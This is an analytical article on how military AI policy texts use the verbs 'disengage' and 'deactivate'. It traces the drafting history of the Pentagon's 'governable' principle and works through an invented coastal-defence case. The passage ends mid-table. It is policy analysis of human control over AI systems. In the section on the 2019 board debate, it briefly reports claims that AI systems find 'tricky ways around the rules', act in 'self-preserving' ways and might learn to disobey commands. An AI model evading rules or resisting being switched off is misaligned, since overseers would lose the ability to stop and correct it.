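# What "disengage" and "deactivate" cover in military AI texts: launched munitions, decision support and whole systems

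## What do military AI texts promise about stopping a system?

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for its use of artificial intelligence (AI). Under the last, "governable", the department commits to building AI with the means to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior" (*DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*). PBS reported a shorter version from Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who said "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a system that misbehaves.

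Governments have since put similar sentences into defence policies, a declaration that dozens of states endorse, and drafts for new international rules. Such a sentence can be called a stop commitment, meaning a statement that people can disengage, deactivate or otherwise halt a military system.

Both verbs apply to "deployed systems", a vague term that could mean a missile on its way to a target, the launcher that fired it, an armed drone circling over a battlefield, a program that proposes targets on a screen at headquarters, or every copy of that program in the armed forces. The principles also apply outside combat, so the system need not be a weapon. Shanahan described the breadth as deliberate, because specific restrictions could go out of date and hamper soldiers. Critics at the time objected to a different vague word. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, said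 that "appropriate", in the principle on human responsibility, "is open to a lot of interpretations". "Systems" is also open to interpretation, which matters because an officer acting on the promise in an emergency must know what to switch off.

### From sensor data to impact

A strike follows a sequence of steps that soldiers call the kill chain. First, radars, drone cameras, satellites and radio receivers collect data, and staff or software merge it into one picture of the area. An analyst or a program then recommends something in the picture as a target and may propose a weapon for it. A commander approves or refuses the strike after weighing the law of war, the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire) and the aim of the operation. If the commander approves, a crew launches the munition. The flight can last seconds or, for some weapons, hours, and many munitions steer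 themselves over the last stretch with a seeker, a small sensor that homes in on the target. The sequence ends at impact. An engagement lasts from the decision to fire until the effect on the target, and it can involve several munitions.

People still do much of this work. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that in the war in Ukraine it takes three to six people for one small piloted drone to hit one target, including a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who makes the decision. Software is taking over parts of the sequence, especially the early ones. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to more AI in designating targets, according to Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's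 reading of internal documents.

Stopping a strike before launch means withholding an order, but after launch someone has to reach the munition itself.

### Munitions, launchers, software and fielded systems

A munition is the item that flies or falls to the target and does the damage. A fire-and-forget munition guides itself to the target after launch, with no further input from the operator. A loitering munition is an armed drone that flies over an area, looks or waits for a target, and destroys itself in the strike. Some munitions can receive orders in flight through a data link, which is a radio or satellite connection. A launcher is the tube, rail or vehicle that holds and fires munitions, usually with a radar and a control system attached. It stays behind after launch and can fire again.

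A decision-support tool analyses, predicts or recommends, and gives a person a label, ranking or suggestion to read. It does not release a weapon. A CSIS paper argues that the distinction between such tools and weapons is out of date, and that any software able to select targets and direct force without further human intervention should itself count as an autonomous weapon system.

A fielded system is one that a force has put into operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. The term can refer to a single item or to a type. "The missile", for example, may mean one round in the air or the whole model, including all the rounds in depots and the crews who train on it.

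The usual reference for what makes a weapon autonomous is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous one whose operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

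A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if a human operator selected its targets. Its technical sophistication matters little, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, also points out. Fire-and-forget missiles therefore qualify, although nobody steers them, provided that crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on. Operators may also select a group of targets, but it must be a particular group, such as a specific flotilla, rather than a model of tank or a general class of target.

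The same weapon can count as autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how it is used. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call to engage or abort, so in practice it runs as a semi-autonomous weapon. The Israeli Harpy, by contrast, has been able to find and destroy radar emitters on its own since the early 1990s, and arguably met the definition of an autonomous weapon long before that definition was written. The Congressional Research Service notes that states have not agreed on a common definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

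### Who writes the texts, and with what force

A defence ministry's policy binds its own staff, much as an employer's rules do. In a 2021 memorandum, the US Department of Defense reaffirmed the 2020 principles for the design, development, deployment and use of AI. In *Responsible AI*, its digital and AI office (CDAO) says that it neither develops nor deploys AI that conflicts with them. Other ministries word their standards differently. The Cove, an Australian Army site, compares the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" with the British one of "appropriate human oversight", which comes from a Ministry of Defence publication of November 2024.

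A ministry can rewrite or waive its own policies. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons, apart from some exempt categories, to pass a review by senior officials before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defense may waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress requires notice of such waivers and of changes to the directive. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive and annual reviews of key guidance after that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new version was due in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The definitions above come from the 2023 edition.

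Groups of states also write such texts, including NATO's principles of responsible use for AI. The most widely endorsed is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, stress that the declaration is not legally binding and adds no obligations under international law. Steene helped to develop the declaration. An endorsing state that ignored it would lose face and might have to explain itself to the others, but would not break a treaty.

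A treaty could come only from a process such as the one in Geneva. There the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 through a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The group's draft elements, the Geneva text, were the starting point for a review conference in November 2026. Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, expected the meeting to debate what could form the basis of a future instrument, but it did not get that far. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reported that the 128 states parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the conference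 settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status remains open. The Geneva text is therefore still a non-binding draft, but it shows what wording government experts have been prepared to discuss.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as guardian of the law of armed conflict, recommended new binding rules on autonomous weapons. Its recommendations carry moral and legal weight with governments but are not binding. The fundamental principles of the law of armed conflict bind every state, whether or not it has endorsed any text on AI.

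### An invented case: the coastal unit

In this invented case, a coastal defence unit guards a strait that warships and civilian vessels share. Its staff use a decision-support tool that merges radar, camera and satellite data, labels every ship and recommends some as targets. An officer approves or rejects each recommendation.

The unit has fire-and-forget anti-ship missiles. The crew enters the position of an approved ship, and the missile finds it with its own seeker. The unit also has loitering munitions, which can circle over the strait and compare their camera images with a stored library of ship types. The library comes from the same developer as the software on shore. A data link connects these drones to an operator unless someone jams it. An air-defence launcher protects the base against missiles and aircraft. In automatic mode, it detects targets and fires without an order, while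 an operator watches and can break off the engagement. Several other units along the coast run the same recommendation software.

An analyst compares the past week's recommendations with a ferry timetable and finds that the software has been labelling one class of passenger ferry as a military landing ship. At that moment, one missile is in flight towards a ship with that label, two loitering munitions are circling over the strait, the launcher is in automatic mode, and the officer has just approved more targets that the crews have not yet fired at.

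Under the US definitions, the missile is semi-autonomous because an officer chose the ship. The loitering munitions are autonomous if the crew sent them to hunt any vessel of a certain type, and semi-autonomous if the crew sent them after one particular ship. The launcher in automatic mode is an operator-supervised weapon system, and it needs no senior review because it defends a staffed base against sudden attack by missiles and aircraft. The software on shore is not a weapon system.

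Every weapon in the unit works as designed, but the target is mislabeled. Such errors also happen outside invented cases. NOTUS recounts that early in the 2026 war in Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. This kind of error enters at the start of the kill chain, and a missile that works perfectly will still hit the mislabeled target.

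### Objects to stop, from one missile to the whole product

The staff now want to stop "the system". They have at least ten different things to choose from.

| What the staff stop | What ends | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| One missile in flight | One missile's attack on one ship | The software, the other approved attacks, the loitering munitions |
| One loitering munition | One search and the strike that might follow | The other loitering munition, with the same ship library |
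| One engagement | All fire at one target, in the air or still on the launcher | Attacks on other ships with the same wrong label |
| One recommendation | One ship's place on the target list | The error itself, which will mislabel the next ferry of the class |
| One function of the software, such as labels for this class of ship | New recommendations that rest on that label | The rest of the tool, approvals already given, munitions in the air |
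| The launcher's automatic mode | Firing without an operator's order | The launcher under manual control, and everything aimed at ships |
| The whole launcher | The base's air defence | Interceptors already in flight, and everything aimed at ships |
| All munitions of one type | Further launches of that type | Those in the air, and other weapons that crews fire on the same recommendations |
| The software at this unit | New labels and recommendations here | Munitions in the air, approvals already given, the copies at other units |
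| The software product everywhere | New labels and recommendations in every unit | Munitions in the air, target lists already passed on, the library inside the loitering munitions |

A stop near the end of the kill chain can save one ship but leaves the cause of the danger in place, while a stop near the start removes the cause but does not recall anything already sent out. In the coastal case, the stop in any single row would not protect the ferries. The staff would have to deal with the missile, the two loitering munitions, the pending approvals and the label, and then telephone the other units.

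Some of these stops would themselves cause harm. The launcher plays no part in the ferry error, but an order to deactivate "all autonomous systems" would apply first to its automatic mode, the most obviously autonomous thing on the base. The crew would then respond more slowly to an incoming missile, and no ferry would be safer. Switching off the recommendation software everywhere would end the mislabelling, but it would also remove the correct labels that other units rely on, some of which keep civilian ships off the target list.

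The action in the last row of the table is also the one that the unit cannot carry out by itself. A widely used product may serve several services under separate contracts. One example in the United States is the Maven Smart System, targeting and intelligence software that the Pentagon made a formal acquisition programme in March 2026. According to CSIS, the Marine Corps and the Army use it under their own licences. The developer might have the technical means to shut such a product down for everyone. But the presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs American departments to ensure that no outside party, including a commercial one, can disable or modify an AI system on which US forces depend without prior approval. If the coastal unit were American and the developer found the ferry error before the analyst did, the developer would need approval before switching anything off.

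## Do "disengage" and "deactivate" mean different things?

The staff of the coastal unit could stop ten different things, but they have only the verbs "disengage" and "deactivate" to guide them. The glossary of Directive 3000.09 defines terms as narrow as "state transition matrix" but neither of these verbs, although the directive reprints the 2020 principle that uses both. For "weapon system", the glossary refers readers to the Department of Defense's general dictionary of military terms, which has no entry for "deactivate" either. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* defines only "artificial intelligence" and "autonomy". Readers have to work out what the verbs mean from how the sentence came about, its grammar and the other verbs that the same officials used.

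### How the sentence changed between 2019 and 2023

The sentence goes back to the October 2019 *AI Principles* of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside technology experts that advises the Pentagon. The draft that members brought to their public meeting called for AI systems able to detect and avoid unintended harm, and to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". Read literally, the draft has the AI itself do the stopping. Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019) interpreted it that way, as a call for military AI that diagnoses its own faults, and considered this beyond the AI of the time.

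The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that the debate "swirled around the 'off switch question'". Danny Hillis, co-founder of the company Applied Invention, wanted the word "human" in the text. He said in Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check* that AI systems find "very tricky ways around the rules" and that their behaviour is sometimes "kind of self-preserving". Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* summarises the opposing argument that systems would have to run slowly enough for people to always be able to step in, which in many cases would defeat the purpose.

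The board members settled on "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" and approved the principles unanimously. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, some of them had felt that the draft left too much to chance. The amended wording mentions humans, but the "or" still allows a stop that only a machine can trigger. Michael McQuade, a board member from Carnegie Mellon University, confirmed at the press conference that the wording was neutral on this point.

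Four months later the Department of Defense adopted its own version without the words "human or automated". This brought back the ambiguity that had bothered Hillis, because the department again promised AI capabilities that themselves have the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems. General Shanahan's remark that "there has to be a way" does not make clear who or what should use it.

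The department also dropped "escalatory or other". "Unintended behavior" still includes escalation, so the promise is strictly no narrower, but the Arms Control Association explained that escalation was why this principle mattered most to arms control specialists. A commander in a crisis, above all a nuclear one, may need to stop a system that has broken no rule and hurt nobody. Brookings reports that the board took the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges as a model, and proposed limits on the force a system may use, separation of AI cyber systems from one another, and several layers of authorisation. The 2020 sentence mentions none of these measures. In one respect the department went further than its advisers, by replacing their "should" with "will".

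In February 2023 the State Department offered the sentence to other governments in a draft declaration, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces. The draft changed "will" back to "should", as one would expect in advice to foreign states, but kept the ability to disengage or deactivate as something designers build into military AI. A further sentence, which the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* also quoted, recommended "other appropriate safeguards" against serious failures. The word "other" makes these safeguards an addition to the ability to stop, not a substitute for it.

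According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), the State Department had announced no endorsing states by the end of October 2023. On 1 November, Vice President Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed a revised text. Under the revised Paragraph J, states should have "appropriate safeguards to mitigate risks of failures". One example is "the ability to respond", such as by disengaging or deactivating the system. A state could therefore claim to follow the paragraph by relying on strict testing and a narrow area of use, without building any way to stop the system. The looser wording may have made the text easier to endorse, but the revision made other changes too, such as dropping the February paragraph on human control over nuclear weapons.

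| Version | Who or what stops the system | Trigger | Place of the ability to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board's draft, October 2019 | The AI, read literally | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | Systems should have it |
| Board's final text, October 2019 | "human or automated" | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | Systems should allow for it |
| Department of Defense, February 2020 | Not stated | "unintended behavior" | The department will build it in |
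| US draft declaration, February 2023 | Not stated | "unintended behavior" | States should build it in |
| Final declaration, November 2023 | Not stated | "unintended behavior" | An example of a response |

The last step has a reasonable defence. Steene and Jenks point out that Paragraph J applies to every military use of AI, and that the safeguard should match the damage a failure could do. An off switch with a trained operator makes more sense for a missile battery than for payroll software. They add that a safeguard can work during design or development, before anyone uses the system. Yet they also quote a description of the declaration that says high-consequence applications "are capable of being deactivated if they demonstrate unintended behavior". That is a firmer commitment than Paragraph J contains, and a reader who knows only the description will expect an off switch that the endorsing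 states have not agreed to install.

### What someone can disengage

"Disengage" can mean to break contact with an enemy or to disconnect a mechanism such as a clutch or an autopilot. For a military AI system it has at least three possible meanings, and the coastal unit could use all of them. An operator could break off an attack by ordering a loitering munition away from the ship it has chosen. The staff could take the AI out of a process while the equipment keeps running, so that the screens still show every ship but no labels. Or the crew could return to manual control, as when they switch the launcher out of automatic mode and fire only on an officer's order. Taking the AI out and returning to manual control often go together, but not always. If the staff switch off the labels at night when nobody is free to identify ships by eye, they have taken the AI out without anyone taking over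 its work.

Grammar favours the engineers' sense. In the 2020 sentence, "disengage" has a direct object, "deployed systems", as it does when a pilot disengages the autopilot, whereas troops disengage *from* an enemy. The scope of the principles also supports this reading. The Defense Innovation Board wrote them for both combat and non-combat systems, and a program that predicts when an engine needs repair has no attack to break off. But missile crews use "engage" to mean attacking a target and will naturally hear "disengage" as its opposite, a meaning the drafters did not rule out.

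The board's members do not seem to have meant two separate actions. Milo Medin, a Google vice president, spoke of the ability "to turn things off". According to the Federal News Network, McQuade wanted the department to be able "to disengage and deactivate that behavior". The phrase joins the verbs with "and" and applies them to the behaviour instead of the system.

If the verbs do differ, the "or" between them weakens the promise, because a developer needs to provide only one of the two. A contractor who builds a manual mode could then say that operators can disengage the AI, even if nobody can shut the machine down. The Defense Innovation Board knew that this standard was modest and chose the principle's wording as a compromise. In a footnote to its supporting document, the board asked whether the department should build AI systems that people can disable completely. It noted that the military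 may already use weapons without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a stricter rule for AI could constrain the department. It also called the worry about AI that learns to disobey commands "not unreasonable".

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) makes a clearer distinction for software that analyses reconnaissance images. It defines governability as a human user's ability to override an AI-based decision at any point or completely deactivate the system. Overriding changes one result and leaves the system running, while deactivating stops all results. The same distinction would be a sensible way to separate "disengage" from "deactivate", but it is not binding on any ministry.

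### How much "deactivate" switches off

Deactivating something makes it inoperative, so the main uncertainty is how much is switched off. The coastal staff could deactivate one function of the recommendation software, the copy at their own base, or the whole product in every unit. "Deployed systems" fits the copy or the product better than the single function, although switching off only that function would do the least collateral harm.

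One clause of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 specifies what operators must be able to deactivate. It requires the human-machine interface, meaning the displays and controls through which people operate a weapon, to "provide clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". The interface must also show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and give feedback on the system's status. The requirement covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The department repeats it among the duties of the armed services and in the list of points that senior officials must verify when they review an autonomous weapon before fielding.

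This clause is more useful to a crew than the 2020 principle because it identifies who acts and sets no condition for acting, so the crew can switch off a function on suspicion alone. The pairing of "activate" with "deactivate" also suggests an ordinary on-and-off control, not just an emergency one. For the launcher on the coast, a clear procedure for leaving automatic mode would satisfy the clause.

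The directive does not list the functions that operators must be able to switch off, or require that they can do so at every moment of a mission. A manufacturer could therefore provide procedures for switching off the camera but none for target recognition. Such a design would fit poorly with the stated purpose of helping operators make good decisions about engaging targets, but a stated purpose constrains manufacturers less than a list of required functions would. The directive also covers only weapons, so it does not apply to the recommendation software that mislabelled the ferries.

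### Terminate, override, intervene

The same directive contains other verbs for stopping, and most of them come with more detail than "disengage" does.

| Words in the directive | Who acts | What stops or changes | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| "terminate the engagement" | The weapon itself | One engagement | It cannot finish within the intended time, area or other limits, and gets no new input from an operator |
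| "intervene and terminate engagements" | Operators of an operator-supervised weapon | Engagements | Before damage becomes unacceptable, including after a weapon failure |
| "override operation" | Operators of an operator-supervised weapon | The weapon's operation | No condition |
| "activate and deactivate system functions" | Trained operators | Functions | No condition |
| "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" | Not stated | Systems | "unintended behavior" |

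"Terminate" is the most specific term. It means ending an engagement while leaving the weapon system ready for the next one. "Override" is broader, since an operator can override a machine by replacing its choice with another, without stopping it. "Intervene" means little by itself, so the department added what the intervention must achieve. When it wrote these definitions, the department could evidently be exact about who stops what. The principle on governability is vaguer, perhaps because it also had to cover finance and maintenance software, but the department then copied it unaltered into a directive about weapons.

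The coastal staff want the ship labels turned off until the developer has corrected them, and then turned back on. "Suspend" would describe this well, but neither the directive nor the declaration contains the word.

Pausing a system that is still learning by trial and reward may distort what it learns, because the interruption becomes part of its experience. In its supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board recommended designs that permit "safe interruptibility", a term from research on such systems. The board called the problem "no easy task", but cited 2016 work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong which showed that learning agents can still arrive at the best behaviour despite interruptions. The problem arises only for software that learns in service, and for that software it matters whether "deactivate" means switching off for good or stopping for an hour.

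### Unintended by whom?

All versions since 2020 share the trigger "unintended behavior", which depends on whose intention is meant. A developer intends the software to recognise landing ships, a commander intends to stop an invasion fleet, and an operator intends to hit the ship at a particular position. These intentions usually agree, but the trigger is ambiguous when they don't.

Elsewhere in the directive, the Department of Defense defined its terms more carefully. An "unintended engagement" is a use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators" did not intend as targets, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A "failure" is an "actual or perceived" loss of intended functionality, and its causes include human error, jamming, decoys and unexpected situations. Under that definition, a failure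 can occur without anything in the machine breaking, and an operator's mistaken perception that functionality was lost also counts. The department could have tied the stop commitment to either term, but it kept "unintended behavior", which it does not define.

Behaviour can be both unintended and lawful. Steene and Jenks make this point about consequences, which may follow from lawful conduct that nobody intended. Suppose the coastal launcher, in automatic mode, shoots down an unarmed enemy reconnaissance drone during a lull that both sides have carefully preserved. The drone is a legitimate target, but the commander did not want to restart the fighting. The board's word "escalatory" expressly covered such a case. Its members also had in mind a military "flash crash", in which opposing AI systems react to each other and produce a result nobody chose.

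A system can also do terrible harm while behaving as its users intend, and then the trigger is not met. The coastal unit's missile is working as designed and only the software on shore has misbehaved, so on a strict reading the promise covers the software but not the missile that is about to hit the ferry. Even the term "unintended engagement" arguably doesn't fit, since the officer did not mean to attack a ferry but did choose that ship. Real cases have the same structure. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, a disaster that Brookings recounts and that involved no machine learning. Nobody aboard wanted to kill civilians, but the missiles hit the aircraft the crew had targeted.

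The definition of an operator-supervised weapon avoids this problem because it requires that operators be able to step in before "unacceptable levels of damage" occur. An outsider can assess damage without knowing what anyone intended.

The trigger requires a system to "demonstrate" unintended behaviour, which suggests that something has already gone wrong. The other units along the coast run the same software, but their copies may not have mislabelled a ferry yet. On a literal reading, those copies have not demonstrated anything, but a cautious commander would switch the function off anyway.

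### Who has to notice

If a system is to be stopped when a trigger occurs, someone has to notice the trigger. McQuade regarded this as the heart of the principle, and Breaking Defense quotes him telling reporters that the department needs a method of detecting when a system does something unintended. The 2020 wording does not quite provide for this, because it applies "detect and avoid" to unintended consequences and disengagement to unintended behaviour, and no clause makes anyone responsible for noticing the behaviour.

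The machine could do it. The Defense Innovation Board wrote that AI systems in risky uses need to "know when they do not know something" and to recognise when they have left the conditions they were built for. The system should then ask an operator for guidance or halt, depending on the task. This works when a system has low confidence in its output, but the ferry software may have high confidence in its labels. The board also warned that prediction tools that constantly receive new data may have no "ground truth", meaning no confirmed answer to check a label against.

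Medin preferred a separate, simpler safeguard. Conventional software with fixed if-then rules could monitor the AI, or hardware could make certain actions physically impossible. Breaking Defense compares this to the interrupter gear on old fighter planes, which kept the machine guns from firing while a propeller blade was in the way. Such a safeguard is reliable because someone specified the forbidden act in advance, so it would catch the ferry error only if an engineer had thought of a rule such as "never recommend a ship that follows a published ferry route".

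That leaves people, and *Ethical Considerations* says that a system is governable only if its users can understand the AI's results and their consequences. But the operator's display shows the system's status, which would be normal even if a missile were about to hit the wrong ship. People also tend to over-trust machines and approve their suggestions without thinking. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* calls for training to reduce this automation bias. The board conceded that humans cannot supervise everything constantly, given the scale, time and cost. For systems that keep learning, it suggested automatic tests with invented cases, which in the strait would mean giving the software known ferries and checking how it labels them.

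Directive 3000.09 assigns some of this work to people far from the operator. Before an autonomous weapon enters service, senior reviewers must verify that monitoring is in place to detect changes in its environment, input data and use, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough for "timely correction of any unintended system behaviors". The practical remedy the department requires for unintended behaviour is therefore a software update.

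In the coastal unit, an analyst with a ferry timetable found the error. The analyst cannot switch off a launcher or redirect a drone, and the crews who can do so see nothing wrong on their displays. The directive requires monitoring for autonomous weapons and controls for their operators, but it sets no deadline for getting a warning from the monitors to the crew.

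## Which texts cover only weapons, and which cover all military AI?

Some texts cover weapons, whatever technology is inside them, and others cover AI, whatever job it does. Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems, so it would entitle the crew of the coastal launcher to a clear procedure for leaving automatic mode. It would not help the analyst who found the ferry error, because software that recommends targets on a screen is not a weapon system. The AI principles of 2020 do apply to that software, but they don't set out a procedure.

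### Nine texts side by side

The United States wrote the AI principles, Directive 3000.09 and the first draft of the Political Declaration. The NATO allies adopted their principles of responsible use in 2021, along with the alliance's AI strategy. JSP 936, a Joint Service Publication from November 2024, sets the British Ministry of Defence's rules for dependable AI. Governments have met at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) since 2023, and the 2024 Seoul summit ended with a "Blueprint for Action". In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on AI in the military domain. The Red Cross recommendations and the Geneva text deal with autonomous weapons.

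| Text | What it covers | Wording on stopping | Force | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI principles | All AI of the Department of Defense, in combat or not | The department "will" build in the ability to disengage or deactivate | Department policy | None listed |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, with or without AI | Controls "will" include clear procedures to deactivate functions | Department policy, with senior review of some weapons | Seven excluded categories; the department can waive reviews |
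| NATO principles | AI that the alliance and its members use for defence | AI "will" allow for steps "such as" disengagement or deactivation | Political commitment | None listed |
| Political Declaration | All military AI | States "should" have safeguards, "for example" disengaging or deactivating | Political commitment | None, but safeguards vary with the consequences of failure |
| JSP 936 | AI across British defence | The standard is "appropriate human oversight" | Ministry policy, which staff must follow | Scrutiny rises with risk |
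| REAIM outcomes | All military AI | States agree that AI needs safeguards against malfunctions | Voluntary endorsement | None listed |
| UN General Assembly resolution | All military AI | "Encourages" states to deal with the risks | Recommendation | None needed, as it sets no duty to stop anything |
| Red Cross position | Autonomous weapons | New rules should ensure "timely intervention and deactivation" | Recommendation to states | Semi-autonomous weapons and decision-support tools fall outside |
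| Geneva text | Lethal autonomous weapons | Limits on time and area, with self-deactivation as one means | Draft | Decision-support tools fall outside |

None of the nine texts is a treaty in force, so their verbs matter a great deal, but they can be misleading. The 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09 used "shall", and the 2023 edition replaced it with "will". In its review, Human Rights Watch objected that "shall" indicates a legal obligation, while "will" only suggests that something is certain to happen. A Pentagon official replied that the change followed the department's style guide, which tells writers not to use "shall". The change probably makes no difference to the department's own staff, since a directive binds them with either wording.

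Paragraph J of the Political Declaration only recommends safeguards, using "should", but the closing part, as reproduced in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), says endorsing states "will" implement the measures, make their commitment public and release appropriate information about how they are implementing it. States therefore make a firm promise to carry out a measure that the text describes loosely. The duty to release information may matter more in practice than the "should", because it gives other governments something to ask about.

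### What Directive 3000.09 includes and leaves out

The Department of Defense directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design through testing and purchase to use. It expressly includes guided munitions that can select targets automatically, so it covers a missile whose seeker can do this as well as the launcher. It applies to weapons that use lethal or non-lethal force, with or without physical impact.

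The department then named seven things to which the directive does not apply:

- cyber capabilities, whether autonomous or semi-autonomous
- unarmed platforms
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser- or wire-guided ones
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

Several of these exclusions are easy to explain. An unguided bomb selects nothing, and the operator of a wire-guided missile steers it to the target, so there is little autonomy to supervise. An unarmed surveillance drone cannot attack anyone, but critics complained that early armed drones escaped proper review because they had entered service as unarmed surveillance aircraft. The 2023 edition requires a new review when a weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially, and Human Rights Watch acknowledges that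 this could address the complaint.

The exclusion of mines is harder to explain. A modern naval mine can lie on the seabed for months, detect a ship with a certain sound or magnetic signature, and explode with no further order. It fits the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system rather well, and is outside the directive's scope only because mines are explicitly excluded. Older treaty law restricts naval mines, but the directive doesn't require anyone to be able to switch one off. The directive also leaves out cyber capabilities, although a program that spreads through an enemy's networks may be as hard to recall as a missile.

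The last exclusion matters most for the coastal unit. According to the directive's glossary, semi-autonomous weapon systems include those that use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators" or for "prioritizing selected targets". If the manufacturer builds the ship-labelling function into the missile battery, the function falls under the directive and its operators must have a clear way to deactivate it. If the same function runs on a computer at headquarters and sends its results to the battery in messages, it probably falls outside the directive, although the software and the danger to ferries are the same.

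The directive also covers some weapons that do not need the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised automatic defences against sudden attacks on staffed bases, ships or vehicles. The exemptions apply only to the review, so the launcher on the coast must still have procedures for trained operators to deactivate functions. Commanders still need specific approval to use it outside the exempt role, for example to turn its automatic mode against ships that are not attacking.

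The deputy secretary's waiver can similarly lift the requirement of senior review and its checklist, but the directive does not extend the waiver to the general design rules. After an urgent waiver, the contractor must still give operators a way to deactivate functions, but the senior reviewers no longer verify that it exists before the weapon enters service.

The directive requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the 2020 principles, and it prints all five, including "governable". A loitering munition with AI image recognition therefore has to meet both the directive's clause on deactivating functions and the "governable" principle's general promise to disengage or deactivate deployed systems. An older heat-seeking missile that follows fixed rules has to meet only the clause. Including the principles does not extend the directive beyond weapons, because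 there they apply only to AI in weapons.

The department seems to have known that the principles could not serve as technical requirements, since in the same directive it told its research chief and its digital and AI office to write "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing them.

### The Political Declaration, from weapons to payroll

The Political Declaration covers "military AI capabilities", and Steene and Jenks say explicitly that this phrase is not a euphemism for autonomous weapons. They list decision support "from the battlefield to the boardroom", the merging of intelligence and surveillance data, and software for finance, accounting, payroll, recruiting and promotion. The declaration's working definition of AI is also very broad. It covers the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns and generating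 recommendations.

Paragraph J, which contains the commitment on disengaging or deactivating systems, covers all of this. Steene and Jenks make this broad scope workable by matching the safeguard to the damage a failure could do, and they treat testing under Paragraph I the same way. Under Paragraph C, senior officials should also oversee AI with "high-consequence applications", which include but are not limited to weapons.

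Their example of a safeguard is an AI that monitors a space launch vehicle and can trigger its self-destruct system much faster than a person who watches instruments and presses a button, which leaves a greater margin of safety. Using a machine to make the stop is consistent with the declaration, which does not state who should respond to unintended behaviour.

To apply the proportionate standard, someone has to judge how serious the consequences could be, and that depends more on the use than on the software. Suppose the program that labels ships in the strait was first used to count harbour traffic. A mislabelled ferry would have made a statistic wrong, and correcting it at the end of the month would have been enough of a safeguard. Once the unit uses the same labels to choose targets, the same error can kill several hundred passengers. The declaration partly covers such a change, because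 under Paragraph H uses should be explicit and well defined. Steene and Jenks explain that vaguer uses make unintended functions and outcomes more likely. But the state that changes the use also decides whether the old safeguard is still "appropriate".

The declaration covers only AI, so it excludes weapons that contain none, however independently they act. For example, a mine that fires when a ship's magnetic field passes a threshold does not seem to perform a task that requires human intelligence. The declaration and the directive therefore overlap, but each covers some systems that the other does not.

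### Six objects sorted

The table shows how the texts differ when applied to particular objects. In it, "AI texts" means the US principles, NATO's principles, the Political Declaration, JSP 936 and the REAIM outcomes. The General Assembly resolution has the same scope but does not call for anyone to be able to stop a system.

| Object | Directive 3000.09 | AI texts | Red Cross position and Geneva text |
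|---|---|---|---|
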